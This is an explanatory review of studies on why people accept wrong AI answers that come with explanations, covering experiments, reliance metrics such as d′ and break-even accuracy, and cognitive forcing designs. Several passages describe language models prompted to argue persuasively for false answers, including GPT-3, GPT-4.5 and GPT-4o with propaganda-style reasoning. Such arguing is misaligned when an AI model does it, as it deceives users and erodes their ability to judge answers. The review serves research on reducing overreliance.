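# Interventions against overreliance on persuasive AI explanations

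## Why people accept wrong answers that come with good explanations

AI systems usually explain their answers. When an answer is wrong, the explanation can make people more likely to accept it. Researchers in human–computer interaction have designed and tested various remedies, but a remedy that makes people more suspicious of wrong answers can easily make them more suspicious of correct ones too.

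A wrong answer can be hard to spot when its explanation reasons correctly from a false premise. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with the help of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In a case from June 2024, a participant had to work out how many grains of rice would go on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and each later square held twice as many as the one before. The answer for a board with n squares is 2ⁿ⁻¹, but ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong. The participant, who used such systems daily, judged the answer correct. The doubling gave no sign of the mistake, because the derivation reads the same whether n is right or wrong. The participant found the error only after checking sources.

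Another participant told the researchers that the more ChatGPT explained, the more they could rely on it. In the first part of the study, before the researchers suggested ways of questioning ChatGPT further, its first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 attempts, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those 13. They were highly confident in those 9 answers, averaging 6.15 on a scale that ends at 7, compared with 5.97 when they agreed with a correct answer. The sample is far too small for these figures to be strong evidence.

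*Overreliance* is accepting a wrong AI answer, and *underreliance* is rejecting a correct one. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these behaviors from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may doubt a system and still take its answer to save time. ChatGPT gave a *one-sided explanation* with its rice calculation, meaning one that supports only the AI's answer. Chatbots give one-sided explanations by default.

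### How a model comes to argue for a wrong answer

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. After the words "This is true because", it will tend to give a reason, whether or not the claim is true. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, used this property to make their test material by having GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for the same statement. One statement was that the black box in a plane is black. For "true", GPT-3 cited a corrosion-proof aluminium paint known as matte black, and for "false", it cited bright orange paint that makes the box easier to see after a crash. Both explanations sound plausible, and the researchers themselves list the statement as true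 and the orange paint as the deception, although flight recorders are actually orange.

Models often explain their answers without being asked. Kim and colleagues think this is likely because developers tune models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed answers. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that models also present made-up content in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else.

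Later models can do this in live conversation. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, told GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, to argue for assigned answers to two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. In their first experiment, 123 students each had five conversations with the model, which always disagreed with the student in the last one. In that conversation, students switched to the model's answer 82% of the time when it was false and 76% when it was true, a difference well within chance. These rates are at the high end because the researchers had picked the question each student was least sure of, and they estimated that 40% would switch by chance alone. Even so, the results give little reason to expect arguments for false answers to be less convincing than arguments for true ones.

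An AI's explanation can be a poor guide to how the AI reached its answer. Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean grounds for thinking the answer correct, which need not be what led the model to it. If the model gives its answer first, the explanation only has to fit that answer. For *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, whether each of 58 students would pass a course, and told it to give the verdict before the explanation. They asked once for a plain explanation, once for a persuasive one, and once for one in the style of propaganda and logical fallacies. The verdict stayed the same for 55 of the students, even though the explanations could differ greatly. For one of these students, "Pass" came once with a sober list of study habits and once with a warning that any other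 view would be "a baseless attack" on the student's potential.

### Three experiments

When an AI is much better at a task than people are, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their score, even if they have understood nothing. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI had this advantage in earlier studies, where people who saw explanations made more accurate decisions. By 2020 those results had led many researchers to believe that explanations helped people work with AI. In one of the studies, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51%, the AI alone 87% and the two together about 75%.

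Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which people and AI did about equally well. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% of the time on the LSAT questions. The team recruited 1,626 people and kept around 100 in each condition. It told participants after every review whether they had been right, and paid a bonus for accuracy that those judging reviews could not earn by copying the AI.

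The AI was a text classifier, which could pick an answer but not write a reason for it. For the reviews, separate software highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. The researchers found no automatic method that gave sensible explanations for the LSAT questions, so one of them prepared a short argument for every option, including the wrong ones, partly from a test-preparation book. The AI had no part in these arguments, so they cannot have reflected how it reached its answer.

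On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and people who also saw a one-sided explanation scored 88%. Explanations did not significantly change the average score on any task. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, people with explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, people who saw one-sided explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most people could spot those mistakes themselves and, after seeing a few, learned to discount the AI.

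Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, the published version of the GPT-3 study, looked at deliberate error. Their 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI verdict and could revise the rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw the bare verdict and the other saw it with GPT-3's explanation. The researchers had filtered the explanations for quality, so participants met GPT-3 close to its best. Adding up the coefficients of the published regression gives the average belief in each case:

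| AI verdict | False headline | True headline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no explanation | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct, with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong, no explanation | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong, with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

The wrong verdict alone caused most of the shift in belief. Adding an explanation moved belief another quarter of a point in the wrong direction for both false and true headlines, which was enough for participants to believe the false headlines more, on average, than the true ones. (The published text gives the extra drop for true headlines as 0.72, but that figure is an interaction term and must be added to other terms to get the actual drop.) Explanations whose reasons did not logically support the verdict were about a third of a point less persuasive on false headlines, so participants paid at least some attention to content.

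The claim in the study's title, that deceptive explanations change beliefs more than honest ones, has weaker support. The researchers had not preregistered that comparison, and if people's first ratings already leaned towards the truth, a false explanation had more room to move them. The result for headlines also did not hold for trivia. Among a further 610 people who rated trivia statements, wrong verdicts shifted belief even more than they did for headlines, but explanations added no significant effect. The black-box example comes from the trivia material, so its labels perhaps deserve some suspicion.

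In the third experiment, Marusich and colleagues used predictions GPT-4o made in March 2025 and its good-faith arguments for them. The tasks were to judge whether a student would pass a course and whether a person earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the task and the prompt. The 320 participants, in groups of 40, each made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether they had been right. Some saw only the prediction, and others saw it with the plain, persuasive or propagandistic explanation.

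People followed the AI more often when it gave a plain explanation than when it gave only a prediction (p = 0.03). More persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, and reliance was somewhat lower in the propaganda group. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four conditions (p = 0.44).

Because the AI was right most of the time, extra agreement spread evenly over its right and wrong predictions should have made people more accurate. When the researchers split the results by whether the AI was right, they found that much of the extra agreement had gone to its wrong predictions. They had not planned this analysis, and with groups of 40 they could easily have missed a small gain or loss in accuracy, so this explanation is likely but not settled. It fits the cancelling effects that Bansal and colleagues saw with a much cruder AI. In a controlled experiment with 308 people,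 Kim and colleagues found that explanations raised acceptance of both correct and incorrect answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that participants judged more AI answers correct when they could read the model's reasoning trace, the working it writes out before answering.

### Two accounts of the cause

Researchers disagree about why this happens, and the disagreement matters because the two main accounts recommend different remedies.

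The first account is that people rely on mental shortcuts. They judge an explanation less by its content than by signs that usually accompany a good answer, such as fluency, detail or the mere presence of a reason. Danry and colleagues trace this idea to a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which people complied more readily with a request that came with a reason, even an empty one. Bansal and colleagues add anchoring, the tendency to rely on whatever information arrives first. In their review tasks, participants saw the AI's answer before they had started to think. If this account is right, an interface could help by getting people to think deliberately before they see the AI's answer, either by delaying it or by asking them to commit to their own answer first.

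On the second account people do weigh something, namely whether checking is worth the trouble. Ibrahim and colleagues connect this to "resource-rational" theories in psychology, which treat human thinking as a sensible use of limited time and attention. In simplified form, a person checks an answer only if

p × d × L > c

where p is how likely they think the answer is to be wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is what the error would cost them and c is the effort of checking. Someone who accepts a wrong answer under these conditions has not necessarily been careless. They may have made a reasonable bet and lost. Each term suggests a remedy. Displays of uncertainty could correct p, and explanations that a reader can verify could raise d and lower c. Higher stakes would raise L, though a designer rarely controls those. Making people pause does little on this view,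 since it adds effort without making the check any cheaper.

Experiments that vary the effort of checking test the second account directly, whereas the evidence above fits either account. Among the participants whose comments Bansal and colleagues analysed, only 17 (5%) said they had used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning, and this was rarer on the LSAT questions, where checking takes more work. This suggests that people weigh the effort, but the results could look the same if most people never thought of checking. Danry and colleagues found no significant evidence that people who are good at resisting their first intuition withstood deceptive explanations better, which is some evidence against the shortcut account. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy thinking resisted GPT-4.5 best, but this fits both accounts because such people are less inclined to take shortcuts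 and also less bothered by the effort.

Both accounts work best when a person could find the mistake by stopping to think or checking, so neither quite covers mistakes that readers miss even after careful scrutiny because they lack a key fact. The participant with the rice question could have rechecked the doubling many times without learning the size of a Go board. A remedy for such mistakes has to bring in information from outside the explanation.

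Researchers have tried making people think before they see the answer, explaining why the AI chose one option over a named alternative, giving arguments for and against the same answer, adding critiques or debates between AI systems, showing how uncertain the AI is, and supplying evidence that people can check for themselves.

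## How to tell whether an intervention helps

To judge any of these interventions, it is enough to measure how often people accept the AI's correct answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. A good intervention makes people accept wrong answers less often without reducing how often they accept correct ones.

In an invented example, an AI is right 80% of the time, and people accept 90% of its correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, they rightly accept 72 (90% of 80) and rightly reject 6 (30% of 20), for a total of 78 good judgments. Intervention A lowers acceptance to 80% for correct answers and 50% for wrong ones. Intervention B lowers acceptance only for wrong answers, also to 50%.

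| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good judgments per 100 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 90% | 70% | 78 | 0.76 |
| Intervention A | 80% | 50% | 74 | 0.84 |
| Intervention B | 90% | 50% | 82 | 1.28 |

Both interventions cut overreliance by 20 points. But for every 4 wrong answers that A stops people from accepting, it makes them reject 8 more correct ones, so they make fewer good judgments overall. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would make 80 good judgments out of 100. People made 78 before any intervention, and only B helps them do better than accepting everything.

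Counts of good judgments measure only whether people correctly accept or reject the AI's answer. Rejecting a wrong answer to a two-choice question also gives the right one, but on an open question the person still has to find it. These counts therefore overstate the benefit of any intervention that leads people to reject more answers.

### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

The last column of the table comes from signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying it to people who watch for AI errors, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used it to analyse how people take AI advice.

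The idea is that each answer leaves a reader more or less convinced. Correct answers are more convincing on average, but both kinds vary, and the usual version of the theory assumes that each kind follows a bell curve of the same width. The reader accepts any answer that is convincing enough to pass a certain level, the *acceptance threshold*. *Discrimination* is the distance between the centres of the two curves, written d′ ("d-prime"):

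d′ = z(acceptance of correct answers) − z(acceptance of wrong answers)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the center. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. In the example, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(70%) is 0.52, so d′ is 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76. Someone who accepts correct and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0, however trusting or suspicious they are.

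Subtracting the percentages would make A look better than it is. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers grows from 20 points to 30, but suspicion alone would have produced most of that growth. If people could tell correct answers from wrong ones only as well as before, and raised their threshold until they accepted half of the wrong answers, they would accept about 78% of the correct ones, compared with 80% under A.

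Berger and colleagues measure the threshold as c, which is minus half the sum of the two z values. A c of 0 means a person leans neither way, and a negative c means they lean towards accepting. A raises c from −0.90 to −0.42. B also raises it, to −0.64, but only because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, and that midpoint shifts when wrong answers become less convincing.

The best threshold for accepting an AI's answers depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the person. Berger and colleagues show that it is best to lean neither way when the two are about equally accurate, and to accept more when the AI is more accurate. The AI was far better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews, so they could have done better just by taking more of its advice. This also explains how A can raise d′ slightly and still do harm. With the discrimination they have under A, people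 would do best to accept about 98% of correct answers and 89% of wrong ones, which would give nearly 81 good judgments per 100. They make 74 because their threshold is far too high for an AI this accurate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also separates the loss from relying too much or too little from the loss from failing to tell the cases apart.

This method has two practical problems. The curves may have different widths, and z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, such as when a participant sees only four wrong answers and rejects them all.

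d′ also measures different things in different studies. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme. Some got recommendations from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, that were right 70% of the time. Here d′ measures how well people detected themes, and the threshold is how much evidence they wanted before saying a theme was present. Recommendations lowered that threshold, most of all when they came with explanations, but d′ and overall accuracy did not differ detectably between conditions. The experiment shows that people can change how they decide without a detectable change in accuracy, but not whether they got better or worse at spotting bad advice.

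### Break-even accuracy

Whether A does harm depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let p be the AI's accuracy, G the fall in acceptance of wrong answers and L the fall in acceptance of correct ones. Per answer, an intervention prevents (1 − p) × G errors and causes p × L, so it helps as long as

(1 − p) × G > p × L

Solving for p gives the *break-even accuracy*, above which the intervention causes more errors than it prevents:

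p* = G / (G + L)

For A, G is 20 points and L is 10, so p* is 20/30, or 67%. A would help with an AI that is right 60% of the time, but not with one that is right 80% of the time. For B, L is zero and p* is 100%, so B helps with any AI that ever makes a mistake.

This treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which they often are not. If accepting a wrong answer costs k times as much as rejecting a correct one, the intervention pays when

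k > p / (1 − p) × L / G

At 80% accuracy the first fraction is 4 and, for A, the second is ½, so A helps only if accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That condition may be easy to meet for a drug dose, if rejecting a correct figure means spending a few minutes checking a reference book, but probably not for a trivia question. The formula also leaves out the time an intervention takes on every answer, right or wrong. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got only a recommendation.

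The same intervention becomes much harder to justify as the AI improves:

| AI accuracy | Errors A prevents per 1,000 answers | Errors A causes per 1,000 answers | A pays if k is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 40 | 80 | 2 |
| 90% | 20 | 90 | 4.5 |
| 95% | 10 | 95 | 9.5 |
| 99% | 2 | 99 | 49.5 |

Experiments tend to sit near the top of this table. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* deliberately showed each participant four correct and four wrong answers, because with a nearly perfect AI every type of explanation would have seemed to work well. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used a classifier that was 86% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, but picked reviews so that it was right on half of them. Such designs suit measuring the two acceptance rates, because a study needs plenty of wrong answers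 to measure the second. But the overall score applies only to an AI that is wrong half the time. In such an experiment, A would raise good judgments from 60% to 65% and look like a success.

The table assumes that G and L stay the same as the AI improves, but they may not. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people rely too much on highly skilled AI agents and too little on less skilled ones, which would leave more overreliance to remove where the AI is good. But a better AI's remaining mistakes may be harder to catch, which would shrink G.

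Sampling error is a more immediate problem. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* had 25 people per condition, so each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgments and could easily be off by several points. A study of that size would often miss a real 10-point fall in acceptance of correct answers when testing for statistical significance. A report of "no significant fall" is therefore weak evidence that L is zero, and even a small L matters when the AI is accurate. If G is 20 points, an L of only 2 points puts the break-even accuracy at 91%.

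Luck can also make people look better at judging AI advice than they are. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a person who cannot tell correct advice from wrong and accepts 7 of an AI's 10 answers, when 7 of the 10 are correct. That person will be more accurate than the AI alone about 18% of the time.

### What the published measures leave out

Researchers have not settled on one measure of whether an intervention helps. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 13 measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance. An intervention that made people reject all AI advice would get a perfect score on overreliance, so that measure alone cannot show whether an intervention helps.

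The accuracy of final decisions, which 16 of the 22 experiments reported, does separate A from B, but it hides how people got there. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and people who accept half of its answers at random, so that half of their decisions are correct. One intervention makes them accept only 3 answers in 10, all of them correct. Another makes them accept 9 in 10, including every wrong one. Both raise accuracy to 60%. (Schoeffer and colleagues use "over-reliance" for accepting more answers in total than the AI gets right, which is not the same as accepting a wrong answer, so their figures need some care.)

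**Relative reliance.** Someone who accepts a correct answer may have judged it well, or may just have had the same answer in mind already. To tell these apart, Schemmer and colleagues have people answer without help, then see the AI's answer, then revise their own if they wish. They count only the cases where one of the two was right at first and the other wrong:

- *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who start out wrong switch to the AI's correct answer.
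- *Relative self-reliance* is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues measured relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance in 199 people working on the hotel reviews. About half also saw highlighted words as an explanation. Relative AI reliance was 30% without the explanation and 39% with it (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 72% without it and 69% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

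Without an explanation, people switched to the AI's answer 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.04. Together, these rates suggest that people could barely tell good advice from bad and mostly kept their first answer, although the researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice.

Berger and colleagues found a similar reluctance to switch across ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes. The AI gave its advice without an explanation and was right 77% of the time. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person was initially wrong, and people took the advice in 34% of these. In another 13, the AI was wrong and the person was initially right, and people took the advice in 20% of these. Per 100 cases, people rejected about 14 correct answers and accepted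 about 3 wrong ones, so an intervention that only made them more suspicious could have prevented few errors. In 16 further conditions with explanations, Berger and colleagues found no consistent change in either discrimination or threshold.

These figures also show why the relative measures are not enough by themselves, since they leave out how often each kind of disagreement occurs. According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person improves on the AI alone only if the correct answers they keep when the AI is wrong outnumber the correct AI answers they reject. The number they keep is relative self-reliance times the number of cases where only they were right. On Berger and colleagues' averages, people kept about 10 correct answers per 100 cases and rejected about 14.

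The relative measures also leave out every case where the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer. Accepting that answer is still overreliance, and a persuasive explanation may make the person more confident in the mistake.

Asking people for a first answer before they see the AI's advice also changes their behavior, because they may stick to that answer. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this kept switching rates low in their study. Asking for a first answer is also one of the remedies for overreliance, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a procedure of this kind. Much of the evidence on other interventions therefore comes from people who had already received this one.

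**False trust.** *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* defines *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, helps people judge how far to believe answers they have already accepted. As a measure of an intervention, it has two faults. First, it depends on how often the AI is right. If people accept 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, false trust is 44% when the AI is right half the time, 16% when it is right 80% of the time and 4% when it is right 95% of the time, although people's behavior is the same. Second, it can fall when people do worse. Intervention A lowers it from 16.3% to 13.5% while causing more errors than it prevents. In the study, false trust was lower with one-sided explanations than with none (43.9% against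 47.3%), even though people accepted more of the wrong answers (58% against 54%). This happened because their acceptance of correct answers rose by more. The study also reports both acceptance rates.

**Balanced verifiability.** Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, wanted a score that a highly accurate AI could not inflate. They collect two verdicts on whether an answer is correct, one from the answer alone and one with the explanation, and sort the answers into four cells:

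| | First verdict was mistaken | First verdict was right |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer is wrong | Does the rater now see the error? | Does the rater still see the error? |
| AI answer is correct | Does the rater now accept it? | Does the rater still accept it? |

*Balanced verifiability*, or v_bal, is the unweighted average, across the four cells, of the share of verdicts that are right once the rater has the explanation. A rater who accepts everything from an AI that is right 90% of the time also judges correctly 90% of the time. But that rater scores 100% in the two cells where the AI is right and 0% in the two where it is wrong, so their v_bal is 0.5, the same as for guessing.

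The drawback of the equal weights is that they amount to assuming that half of the AI's answers are wrong and that half of the rater's first verdicts are mistaken. Even without the second assumption, A would raise the balanced score from 0.60 to 0.65, because 50% accuracy is well below A's break-even point. A better v_bal is therefore a reason to think that explanations help readers tell right from wrong, but it does not show whether the change is worth making for an AI that is usually right.

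Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters in their main experiments. They compared three of these models with 19 undergraduates on 40 maths problems and found moderate agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Scores from such raters are only indirect evidence about human readers.

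## Making people think before they accept the answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is an interface feature that makes people think before they can accept an AI answer. It is the natural remedy if people accept wrong answers because they take mental shortcuts.

The idea comes from medicine, where many diagnostic errors result from bias or from combining information badly, not from a lack of medical knowledge. Medical schools can warn students about such biases, but the warning may come years before the decision. In 2003 the emergency physician Pat Croskerry described forcing strategies for clinicians, which act at the moment of decision. A doctor might have to go through a checklist, stop for a "diagnostic time-out" or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence that such measures improve diagnosis more than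 teaching does, and applies the idea to AI advice.

### Six variants

Buçinca and colleagues built three designs, all of which change when people see the AI's answer:

- People answer alone, then see the AI's answer and explanation, and then keep or revise their own answer. The researchers hoped that a disagreement would make people curious about the AI's reasons.
- People wait. A message tells them for 30 seconds that the AI is processing the image, and only then does its answer appear. They can form a guess in the meantime and use the explanation to test it.
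- People click a button when they want to see the AI's answer. This is the mildest design, since anyone can click straight away.

Other researchers have changed what people must do with the AI's output. A partial explanation leaves out some of the AI's reasoning, so the reader has to work out the rest. An explanation can also be phrased as a question, so that people assess a claim themselves instead of being given the verdict. When an AI plans a document before writing it, people can be prompted to identify the plan's assumptions before they read the document.

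All six add effort, which should do little by itself if people skip checks because checking is not worth the trouble. Even then, answering first gives people whose answer differs from the AI's a new reason to think the AI may be wrong, and so to check.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues showed people photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavor. People chose each ingredient from a list of about ten.

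The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. It was right on 75% of the meals. On the others, it failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing the next-highest ingredient, which was always a low-carbohydrate food. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognized and gave four replacements, with estimates of how much each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. When the AI was wrong, these estimates were sound but were for the wrong ingredient. People could catch these mistakes without special knowledge by comparing the list with the photo to see what was missing.

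The team recruited 260 American adults online, paid them $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work and offered $3 to the best performer in each batch. It excluded 49 people who kept removing ingredients that were not on the plate, and another 12 who had seen only designs that the paper does not cover. The remaining 199 each used two designs, with 12 scored meals per design, 3 of which came with a wrong AI answer. Some designs gave no AI help, some gave the AI's answer and explanation at once, and some used forcing. For the choice of ingredient to remove, the averages were:

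| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: chose correctly | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |
| All meals: chose correctly | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think before they accepted the AI's answer cut overreliance by 16 points and more than tripled correct choices on meals where the AI was wrong. They still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Across all meals, forcing people to think barely changed accuracy.

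If people did better where the AI was wrong and about the same overall, they must have done worse where it was right. Buçinca and colleagues do not report that figure, but it follows from the others. Three quarters of the meals had a correct AI answer, so

accuracy over all meals = 0.75 × accuracy where the AI was right + 0.25 × accuracy where it was wrong

Solving for the missing term gives:

- explanation at once: (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72%
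- forcing: (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67%

When the AI was right, choosing correctly meant accepting its answer, so forcing lowered acceptance of correct answers by about 5 points. This estimate is inferred from rounded averages. If the published standard errors were independent, its standard error would be about 4 points, so the true loss could be zero or more than 10 points.

Forcing people to think first raised correct choices by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered them by 5 points when it was right. The gain is measured in correct choices because people who rejected a wrong suggestion did not always choose correctly. With these effects, forcing breaks even when the AI is right 19 / (19 + 5), or 79%, of the time. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the effects stayed the same, forcing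 would prevent about 10 errors per 1,000 meals and cause about 48.

Forcing probably made people somewhat better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, as well as harder to convince. The acceptance rates give a d′, a measure of that ability, of about 0.2 with an immediate explanation and 0.5 with forcing. If people had only raised their acceptance threshold until they followed 48% of the wrong suggestions, they would have accepted about 57% of the correct ones, compared with the 67% inferred above.

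The results look weaker for the whole task, which also required choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, 3% of choices were fully correct with an immediate explanation, 9% with forcing and 18% with no AI. People copied the AI's full wrong answer slightly less often under forcing (26% against 30%), but that difference could be chance. Across all meals, accuracy was 35% with an immediate explanation and 33% with forcing. The same arithmetic again implies that forcing lowered accuracy by about 5 points where the AI was right, but it raised accuracy by only 6 points where the AI was wrong, so the break-even accuracy falls to about 56%.

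The averages also combine the three forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them, so the experiment cannot show whether answering first, waiting and clicking all help or one of them produced most of the effect.

### Who benefits, and who minds

Forcing people to think might only help those who are willing to do it. Psychologists call this willingness *need for cognition*, a stable trait reflecting how much someone enjoys effortful thought. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questionnaire items and split participants at the median score.

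| | Explanation at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Higher half: followed the AI when it was wrong | 77% | 57% |
| Lower half: followed the AI when it was wrong | 50% | 37% |
| Higher half: removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 29% |
| Lower half: removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 9% | 26% |
| Higher half: gave the full right answer when the AI was wrong | 2% | 11% |
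| Lower half: gave the full right answer when the AI was wrong | 3% | 6% |

The researchers concluded that cognitive forcing mostly benefits people with a high need for cognition. Because these people already did better on the task, forcing may widen the gap between them and people with a low need for cognition. The researchers call this an "intervention-generated inequality", a public health term for the gap that results when a measure helps everyone a little but helps advantaged people most.

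The evidence that the two halves responded differently is weaker than it seems. Both got much better at finding the right ingredient and followed wrong suggestions about a quarter less often than before, although only the higher half's fall was statistically significant. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ, and Buçinca and colleagues report no direct test of the difference. The clearest gap is in fully right answers, which rose by 9 points in one half and 3 in the other, but each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so that gap could also be due to chance.

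Other work makes it plausible that some people benefit more than others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier findings that people with a high need for cognition also gain more when an AI gives them an explanation without a recommendation, which likewise leaves more of the thinking to them.

Another possible drawback is that users dislike forcing. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they trusted the AI, how much they would like to use the system often, how difficult the task was and how complex the system was. Averaged over everyone, forcing significantly changed only the complexity rating, which was 2.95 with forcing and 2.64 without. People did not find the task harder. Trust and liking were slightly lower with forcing, but within the range of chance.

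The dislike came from the higher half, who also seemed to gain the most from forcing. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their wish to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44, while the lower half's ratings hardly changed.

The paper's summary goes further, saying that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Part of the evidence is that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. But people who trust an AI will follow more of its wrong suggestions under any design, so these correlations do not show that people resent having to think.

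Even mild dislike of a forcing design matters if people can switch to something easier. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a commentator, Riva, who expects professionals in healthcare or law to tolerate some friction but says consumers typically abandon systems that demand effort, however useful the effort would be. Forcing can also take time. If the 30-second wait worked as well as the average forcing design, it would add 50 minutes to every 100 decisions and produce about one more correct choice. This is one reason some researchers trigger forcing only when a person's trust is high, and others try paying people for accuracy.

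### Whether a first answer protects people

Officials who use AI advice often see it before they have formed a view. In Catalonia, a system called RisCanvi rates how likely prisoners are to reoffend, and officials then confirm or change the rating. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that officials disagree with the system 3.2% of the time. The obvious reform is to make officials record their own judgment before they see the rating.

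Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave verdicts that matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group judged each case alone, then saw the AI's verdict and confirmed or changed it. The other group confirmed or changed the AI's verdict first, then gave a judgment with the verdict no longer on the screen. In the third case, the shares of people who gave the right rating were:

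| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment without the AI's verdict on the screen | 66% | 37% |
| Decision with the AI's verdict on the screen | 43% | 34% |

The top row, the study's main result, shows that seeing a wrong verdict damages later judgment. It does not show that judging first protects people, because the 66% figure comes from people who had not yet seen the wrong verdict. After they saw it, only 43% gave the right rating, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34%. Comparing the two groups' final decisions, 43% against 37%, leads to the same conclusion.

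Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first, and 15 of the 76 who saw the AI first, accepted the wrong verdict outright. Most of the other errors were ratings of "medium", chosen by 32 people in the first group and 35 in the second. A measure of overreliance that counts only full agreement misses people who read seven statements pointing to innocence and then settled on "medium", even though the AI still led them away from the right answer.

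The second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, gave much the same result. The researchers removed the ambiguous statements to make the right verdict obvious, and the AI was wrong in three cases. With the wrong verdicts on the screen, 31% of those who judged first were right in all three cases, compared with 30% of those who saw the AI first. At least one wrong verdict was accepted by 21% of those who judged first and 24% of those who saw the AI first. Agudo and colleagues analysed these on-screen decisions only for the AI's wrong verdicts, so their experiments do not show how judging first affects acceptance of correct ones.

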